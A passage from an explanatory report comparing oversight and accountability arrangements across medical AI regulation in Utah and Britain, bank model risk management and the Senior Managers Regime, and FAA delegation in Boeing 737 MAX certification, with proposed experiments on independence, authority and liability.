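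The results are limited evidence so far of how safe the AI would be by itself, because physicians were still reviewing its work, the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. If the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised the rate of agreement. The AI and the reviewer could also overlook the same risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without that record, the AI and the physician could both be unaware of a recent kidney disease diagnosis from another clinic and approve the same unsafe renewal.

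Utah has begun an independent review. It would be most informative if it gave outside physicians the same requests and the full record, but not the AI's answer, then graded each disagreement by the harm it could cause.

The pilot also shows that being able to object to a program does not mean being able to stop it. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter demanding an immediate shutdown, but officials kept the program running (Medical Economics, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the reply from the state's licensing division and its AI office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, the board had expertise but no control. Five months of company-reviewed data cannot settle whether the officials were right to overrule it.

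### The new British recommendations

Britain may soon run something similar. In September 2026, a national commission that the MHRA had set up published 44 recommendations on medical AI. One was staged authorisation, in which a new AI model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation after performing well in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The commission also wanted monitoring throughout a device's life, public information about safety problems and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

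The government has accepted the recommendations (MHRA, *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you*, 2026), but most still need detailed rules. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by the end of December on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation next year on how to classify them (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). It is also starting to trial ways of monitoring devices once hospitals are using them.

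Several recommendations address the safety officer's problem. HTN reports that the commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each maintain, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract for the scan tool could require the vendor to telephone the duty radiologist if the tool's performance drops. The commission also wants a toolkit to help providers judge whether they are ready for AI.

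The proposed fines, however, are for manufacturers that break the law. Unless another body, such as the Care Quality Commission, took on enforcement, hospitals would still assess their own compliance with DCB0160, including whether they had written the required report, as they have since 2012. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supplied research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely at scale.

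### A comparison between hospitals

NHS England could test whether a named safety officer makes a safety standard work by randomly assigning hospitals to four arrangements, all using the same AI tool. Comparing hospitals that already have a full-time safety officer with those that do not would be a poor test, because hospitals with an officer are probably better managed in other ways.

| Arrangement | Paid hours for safety work | Who answers for it | Outside inspection |
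|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | As now | As now | None |
| Shared team | Extra | Several staff jointly | None |
| Dedicated officer | Extra | One named clinician | None |
| Inspected officer | Extra | One named clinician | Unannounced, with published results |

The shared teams and the officers with extra hours would have equal time and the same power to suspend the tool, so any difference between them would come from having one person answer for the work. Comparing current practice with the shared teams would show the combined effect of time and authority, and the final row would show what inspection adds.

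Researchers could judge the results by planting faults, much as the hospital planted scans to test its radiologists. They might send a test alarm on a Saturday night, or a notice that a software update had changed which scanners the tool supports, and record whether the hospital took the right action within a day. Counting safety case reports would be a bad measure, because inspection would almost certainly produce more reports even if safety didn't improve, and patient deaths would be too rare to use.

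If hospitals now respond in time to 40% of planted faults, the researchers would need about 27 hospitals for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. This assumes five faults per hospital and some similarity between responses at the same hospital. That makes 108 hospitals in total, a large number but fewer than the 187 non-ambulance trusts that received the survey. Assessors who did not know each hospital's arrangement could also grade the safety cases, perhaps with the quality tool that Oskrochi and Grimes published in 2026.

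If dedicated officers did no better than shared teams, hospitals could stop worrying about who is named as responsible and spend the money on more hours for safety work. If only the inspected officers improved, the missing element would be a forum for officers to answer to, and the Care Quality Commission would have good reason to inspect. A rise in paperwork with no change in response times would support the sceptics. If none of the arrangements helped, the NHS should probably put more effort into testing products centrally and building automatic safeguards.

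Studies of this kind of role take years. THIS Institute evaluated a comparable NHS post, the patient safety specialist, between 2022 and 2024, and its larger follow-up will not finish until 2028. But NHS England is already reviewing DCB0129 and DCB0160, and it could save some time by introducing the revised standards in randomly chosen hospitals first.

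## Finance: whether model checks need independent and personally liable people

English hospitals must appoint safety officers, but most gave them little time, and no outside body routinely inspected their work. Finance has the arrangements that most hospitals lack. Large American banks employ specialists to look for flaws in their models, and government examiners review the results. In Britain, regulators can fine the senior manager responsible when something goes wrong. Official investigators have described in detail how some of these arrangements failed.

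### How a bank checks a model

American bank regulators define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which small businesses will default on a loan within a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, describes the stages that model would go through.

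The developers state what the model is for, then choose the data and the method. They test it on loans they did not use to build it, including loans from later years, because a model can fit past loans well and still predict new ones badly.

Validators then ask whether the data, assumptions and method suit the model's purpose, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. They also compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 5,000 businesses a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If businesses failed independently, 130 or more would default by chance only about once in 500 times. But businesses tend to fail together in a recession, so validators who see 130 defaults have to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual.

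An authorized person then approves the model, perhaps only for loans below a certain size. The bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with results, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if the gap between them grows.

Effective challenge should continue through all of these stages. It requires expertise, independence and standing, and a validator who lacks any of them is likely to fail. One who knows little about small businesses might accept the recession as an excuse, and one whose bonus depends on the volume of lending might not look for a fault. A validator without standing might find and report the fault, but the head of lending could use the model anyway.

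### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2026 all three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

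| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators | Generally people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Quality depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its importance |
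| Board of directors | Oversees model risk together with senior management | Absent from the section on governance |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 changes the guidance on independence less than it appears to. SR 11-7 already described independence as a means of getting the incentives right, to be judged by actions and outcomes. SR 26-2 still says challengers should be independent enough to stay objective, and it warns about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. But if a bank proposes moving its validators into the lending department, they can no longer object by citing a sentence on who should generally do validation.

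A good reason to put rigour first is that a separate department that doesn't understand the model will not find many of its faults. However, rigour is harder to inspect than independence. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whom the validators report to, but may have to repeat some of their analysis to judge its quality.

SR 26-2 is also unenforceable. A bank will not face "supervisory criticism" for ignoring it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A rule the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. But in the 2026 text the point appears in the introduction, where a manager who wants to save money on validation will easily find it.

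The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine learning. Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' accounts and feeds the summaries into its default model. SR 26-2 covers the default model but not the language model, even though a bad summary would make the prediction less accurate. The bank has to design its own controls for the summaries. In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

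### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made trades so large that other traders nicknamed the trader responsible "the London Whale". Reports published in 2013 by the bank's task force and a US Senate subcommittee describe how the bank began using a new risk model in January 2012, when SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months.

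The model calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose. If daily value at risk is $100 million at the 95% level, losses should exceed $100 million on only one trading day in twenty. In January the unit's figure rose enough to push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, while the unit hurried to introduce a model that would produce a lower figure.

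A mathematician in the unit who had never built a model of this kind before built this one. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand. A separate model review group required only limited back-testing, which compares the model's past estimates with actual gains and losses. The group noticed the manual copying but approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the process. The unit had not done so when the bank dropped the model in May. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure and may have been more willing to overlook such flaws.

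The new model cut the unit's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, and the bank was back under its limit. By the end of March, the face value of the derivatives portfolio had reached $157 billion, about three times its size at the end of 2011.

The task force later found an arithmetical error in one spreadsheet. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the correct result would be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

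Thorough back-testing could probably have exposed a fault of that size. Losses should exceed a correct 95% estimate on about 13 of 250 trading days. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses would exceed an estimate half that size on about 51 days.

Supporters of the 2026 wording can cite this case because the reviewers did a poor review even though they did not work for the trading unit. Critics can respond that the unit apparently managed to rush people who were supposed to be independent of it. SR 26-2 also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, provided it considers extra controls, and a unit that had just broken its risk limit would have claimed such a need.

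A better model might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly responded by raising the limit, disputing the measure or waiting for the breach to end.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lacked a much simpler check. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

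The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was meant to stop once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the function and reused the order marker that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. When trading opened, orders with the marker started Power Peg on that server, and it kept buying and selling because it no longer had a working count of the shares traded.

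No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required one to. A checker would have needed only to compare the files on eight servers, which takes no expertise in risk models and no separate reporting line.

Knight also had warnings. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live trading system. It corrected that mistake but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. On the morning of the accident, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff before the market opened, each referring to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

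Once the orders began, staff could change the system but had no procedure for such an emergency. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls complied with the rule. Those controls must include automatic limits that stop erroneous orders and orders above set financial thresholds. The SEC found that Knight's 2012 certificate lacked a statement that its controls complied, so the case can't show what a proper certificate would have achieved. A chief executive could not have known about the eighth server, so certification could have helped only if preparing for it had led someone to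 ask how the firm checked its installations. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and charged no individual.

An automatic limit would have been the most reliable protection because it would not have depended on anyone reading an email. This supports the case for technical controls, but someone at Knight had to connect the limit to the router, and nobody did so for more than a year after the SEC adopted its rule.

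The SR 26-2 guidance would not have applied to the router even at a bank, because it excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Sending orders until they are filled requires no such theory.

### The Senior Managers Regime

The UK adopted a more personal form of accountability after the financial crisis. According to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime began in 2016, when confidence in how regulators oversaw the industry was low. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, run it together.

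A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief of operations. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that defines the part of the business he or she answers for. The regulators can act against a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules emphasises "personal culpability", which depends on whether the person's conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard.

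In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform that failed almost immediately. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The main supplier, a sister company of TSB, had assured Abarca that it was ready, and he relied on those assurances. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed the supplier properly, including by checking whether it could do the job. The duty therefore required a manager to question the evidence as well as obtain it.

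The regime had applied to banks for two years when this failure happened, so the threat of a fine did not prevent it. But one failure doesn't show that the regime is useless, because any failures it prevented by making managers elsewhere more careful would have left no case to report.

The broader evidence is mostly opinion. In the PRA's own evaluation of 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group. The government's review heard from 58 respondents in 2025, many of them firms and trade bodies with an interest in lighter rules. Most favoured removing the certification regime from legislation. That regime requires firms to assess less senior staff every year and issue each a certificate. Several respondents said the certificate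 had become a formality, while a small minority thought it supported a culture of accountability below the top managers. Neither the survey nor the review measured whether customers suffered less harm.

### The reforms of 2026

In April 2026 the government announced that it would loosen the regime. Together with the regulators, it aims to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". It intends to take the certification regime out of legislation and let the regulators design a lighter version. For some senior roles, a firm would assess the candidate itself and notify the regulator of the appointment, instead of waiting for approval. These changes need an act of Parliament.

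Managers whom a firm appoints this way would have the same duties and face the same penalties as the others, so the reform would leave liability unchanged but weaken the outside check on who takes the job. Some respondents saw a risk that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from, for example, a parent company's headquarters. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports a similar warning from lawyers about the FCA's proposals. But respondents also told the government that fewer approvals would speed up hiring and let the regulators concentrate on the most important posts.

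### A senior manager for AI

No senior management function covers AI specifically. According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a blog post by the recruitment firm FD Capital, the regulators consulted on creating one, the industry objected and the regulators agreed with the objection. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* reports that the regulators think the existing regime already provides accountability for AI. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, left the regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

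Responsibility therefore depends on which part of the business uses the AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to focus on the chief of operations, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But a manager in charge of loans, insurance claims or complaints could also be liable for AI used in that area, and probably could not avoid liability by saying the other two were responsible.

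A dedicated AI manager would give the regulator one person to question, and might notice when the head of lending and the chief of operations each expected the other to monitor a tool. But that person would also be an ideal liability sink, because they would answer for lending decisions without running the lending business, and the head of lending could stop asking how the tool worked. Under the present arrangement, FD Capital writes, "Nobody gets to say 'that is the AI person's job'". A firm could get most of the benefit of a dedicated role by listing every AI tool with the senior manager who answers for its results and the one who monitors it. Addleshaw Goddard recommends something close to this.

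What counts as a reasonable step is less clear. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can yet fix the causes. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. For 95% of customers the decision is the same as before, but for the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not culpable, but thinks the point is arguable under the current rules.

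Whether the manager acted reasonably should depend largely on what they did after approving the tool. If it handles 10,000 cases a year, it harms 500 customers, or about 42 a month. A manager who had someone check a sample of decisions every month could have found the problem after about 42 customers had been harmed, while one who waited for an annual report would have found it after 500. The regulators could say how often they expect such checks for a given level of harm, which would give managers more guidance than the word "reasonable".

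In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have before they could defend their use of AI. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be holding back adoption. Members of TheCityUK, a trade body, wanted clarity on how the regime applies to particular uses of AI, but they disagreed about further guidance. Some favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted more guidance only where there was evidence of a problem.

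### What the FCA found in October 2026

The FCA replied on 19 October with examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew them from its supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI testing schemes (the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). The guidance covers governance and accountability, operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruption), and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones (LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026)).

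The FCA found that governance was lagging behind the use of AI, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026). It also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). TSB relied too heavily on a supplier in 2018, and this problem is harder to solve when the supplier will not reveal how its model works.

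Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 firms had failings and that lawyers expect enforcement to follow. The figure gives little indication of how serious the failings were. Firms that volunteer for a testing scheme also differ from those that don't, so the findings are more useful for identifying weaknesses than for measuring how common they are.

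They do show that accountability for AI can remain unclear even in an industry where the law has required named senior managers for a decade. A Statement of Responsibilities that covers "retail lending" doesn't settle who monitors the vendor's updates. People disagree about whether the guidance will help. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

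In November, the UK FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use AI agents. The American model guidance leaves out this kind of AI.

### Separating independence, authority and personal liability

Each of the three failures involved the checkers' independence, their power and what they had to lose, although the failures are often cited as proof that checks need one of these in particular.

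| Case | Independence | Authority | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | A separate group reviewed the model, apparently under pressure | The group could set conditions, but nobody enforced them | Some executives lost pay afterwards |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nobody checked the technician's work | Staff could intervene but had no plan | The chief executive had to sign a yearly certificate |
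| TSB, 2018 | The supplier vouched for itself | The manager could have challenged the supplier | The PRA fined the manager |

Investigators also write long reports only about disasters. To learn what each condition contributes, researchers would have to vary one at a time.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random to some factories and paid them from a central fund. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. However, the researchers also rechecked some of the new auditors' readings and later paid the auditors for accuracy,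 so part of the effect came from checking the auditors' work.

A bank could run a cleaner test by planting known faults, such as JPMorgan's division by the wrong number, in copies of real models and giving them to validators of similar skill. Half would report to the business that wanted the model and half to the chief risk officer, with the same time, pay and powers. If both groups found and reported the same number of faults, SR 26-2 would be right to put little weight on structure.

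A test of authority would examine what happens after a validator finds a fault. All the validators would report the same faults, but only half could block a model until its developers had corrected them. The bank would count the faults that remained when the models went into use and the sound models that the validators had delayed. At JPMorgan the reviewers noticed the manual spreadsheets, so this test is more relevant to that part of the case than the test of independence is.

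Changes to marriage law in nineteenth-century New England created something close to an experiment on personal liability. Bankers there risked their own wealth if their bank failed. New state laws then stopped a husband's creditors from taking property his wife had brought to the marriage, but only for couples who married after the change. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) finds that banks whose managers had married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

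This is good evidence that personal liability makes bankers take fewer risks. It is weaker evidence that liability helps them find faults in a model, because a frightened manager can reduce risk by refusing loans without understanding the model any better. Those bankers could also lose much of their household's wealth, which is much more than is at stake in modern cases.

The British regime offers a weaker comparison. It applied to banks from 2016 and to most other financial firms only from the end of 2019, so researchers could compare how often the two groups harmed customers in the years between. But banks also faced other new rules in that period, so any difference would be hard to attribute to liability. The planned British reform won't provide a better comparison, because it changes who vets managers without changing what they risk.

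The American change is more promising for studying independence because some banks will probably move their validators into business units and others will keep them separate. Banks that choose to move them may be less careful in other ways, so researchers would need to compare each bank's record before and after. That requires banks to start recording now what each validator objected to, who decided what to do about it, and whether the model was already in use.

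## Aviation: whether a manufacturer's own staff can sign off its safety

Many of the engineers who decide whether a Boeing aircraft meets the government's safety rules work for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises them to act on its behalf. This is similar to a bank moving its model validators into the lending department. American aviation has used this arrangement for decades, and flying became steadily safer for most of that time, but then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

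### How an aircraft earns its certificates

An aircraft needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules, and a production approval allows the manufacturer to build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate (FAA, 2026).

To get a type certificate, engineers ask what would happen if each system failed or acted when it shouldn't, and rate the worst effect. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and how much work must go into the software under DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators accept.

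| Worst effect of a failure | Highest tolerable chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or an overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, or minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
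| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. A failure with a one-in-100,000 chance per hour would happen about 30 times a year across the fleet, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would happen about once in 330 years. Under the rules for airliners, there is also a requirement that no single failure, however unlikely, may have a catastrophic effect.

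Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will break, but not how likely a programmer is to have made a mistake. DO-178C therefore regulates how engineers develop software. They have to trace each requirement to the code and test the code more thoroughly at each higher level. Suppose software should lower an aircraft's nose only if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level C, the tests have to run every line of code, which one test might do. At level B, they also have to cover both decisions, to lower the nose or not, which takes two tests. At level A, the highest, they also have to show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself, which takes at least four.

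Under DO-178C, a check is independent if the person who verifies the work did not do it, but both people can have the same employer. The standard also takes the severity rating of a failure as given. If engineers rate a failure too mildly, programmers can meet every objective for that rating and still do too little.

### How the FAA delegates

The FAA's own engineers make only some of the findings that lead to a certificate. Through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the agency lets a company use a unit of its own employees to certify on the agency's behalf. The FAA describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company. Boeing pays the unit's members, who check designs and test results against the government's rules.

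The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers and deal with them directly. In 2005, a rule began to replace this system with one that let each manufacturer choose the engineers and put its own managers between them and the FAA.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily. The tests in DO-178C would not catch this, because the code would be responding correctly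 to a false reading.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. The milder rating was based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and the response time assumed in federal guidance was four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

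In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit, at roughly 0.27 degrees a second. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would face about 1.1 degrees of unwanted movement, and one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then activate again. The committee found that Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after this change.

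Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

Boeing's delegated engineers knew more. The committee documented four cases in which they did not pass on important information.

| When | What delegated engineers knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | One agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
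| From 2012 | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react | At least four knew, and none told the FAA |
| 2016 | Faulty sensor data could trigger MCAS, and pilots might struggle if it activated repeatedly | One warned colleagues, who discounted the concerns, but did not tell the FAA |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | One accepted Boeing's plan to postpone the repair until 2020 |

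On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention that they had switched it off. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

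Pilots could overcome the fault, but the crew that did so had an extra person with no other duties. Boeing's assumption about reaction times might have been reasonable for pilots who knew about MCAS and expected it to fail, but most pilots did not know it existed.

### The signature and the pressure

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, signed for the design at Boeing and approved the 2016 redesign. He later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken so long to react. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised, though he said that in a sense "all of them worked for me". His approval identified who was responsible, but it did not ensure that he knew what others at Boeing knew.

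Boeing also had strong financial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey recorded perceptions of pressure, so it cannot show how many engineers changed a finding because of it. But if many engineers were afraid to report pressure, Boeing's official count of complaints would have been too low to be a useful safeguard.

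Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The report accepts that not all four cases broke the rules. For example, Boeing said that it did not have to give the FAA the documents that recorded the slow reaction. If that is right, the rules let a company withhold the most important information from the regulator.

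### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority today

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how crews will behave. It must also approve the engineers a manufacturer picks for its delegated unit. Company managers who interfere with those engineers can be fined.

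The FAA has since certified two later versions of the aircraft. When it approved the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, the agency said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). It had also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. In October it approved the larger MAX 10, which has what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to do so in 2027. Technical problems caused some of that delay, so its length does not show how much closer oversight slows certification.

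Boeing kept its delegated unit throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authority for three years. But the company lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA restored part of that power, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued the certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, subject to FAA oversight.

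The alternating weeks come close to an experiment on whether a manufacturer's staff can replace the regulator's, but they covered only the final check, which determines whether an aircraft matches its approved design and is in a safe condition. That check would not reveal that the design itself relied on one sensor. Boeing's inspectors also knew the FAA was comparing results. Similar findings could mean both groups missed the same defects. The FAA could have tested this by having both groups inspect some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's results.

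Other evidence on production is less reassuring. In January 2024 a panel came off a MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not properly refitted the bolts that held it. Later that year, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), found that those processes were not effective. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing has since paid a $3.1 million penalty for 737 production and safety violations. The penalty is about the size of the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit, of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

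### The defence of delegation

Supporters of delegation can cite the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, who told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA has an interest in defending its own system, but it does seem short of staff. In February 2026 the inspector general found that it had too few inspectors to oversee safety risks in United Airlines' maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). That finding concerns maintenance rather than certification, though both draw on the same agency's budget.

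A regulator can add staff more easily than expertise. The engineers who know most about a new flight-control system are usually the ones who built it, and a government that hired them would have to keep their knowledge current. Delegation can also free the regulator's staff to look for problems where they start. When the FAA first let Boeing resume issuing some certificates, it argued that its inspectors could then spend more time watching production (FAA, 2025).

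The safety record also suggests that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. By the FAA's count, the rate of deaths on American commercial flights fell by about 95% in the two decades before the MAX crashes, and manufacturers' employees made many of the certification findings throughout. But the form of delegation changed during those decades, aircraft gained better engines and systems that warn of high ground and nearby traffic, and airlines learned a great deal from accident investigators. The record therefore can't show whether delegation contributed to the improvement, or whether flying would have been even safer without it.

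A regulator's employees can also face pressure. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including on the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe that safety concerns would be addressed, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why colleagues did not report them, and 43% thought that the FAA delegated too much. Replacing Boeing's engineers with FAA staff might not have made it safer for the people checking the aircraft to object.

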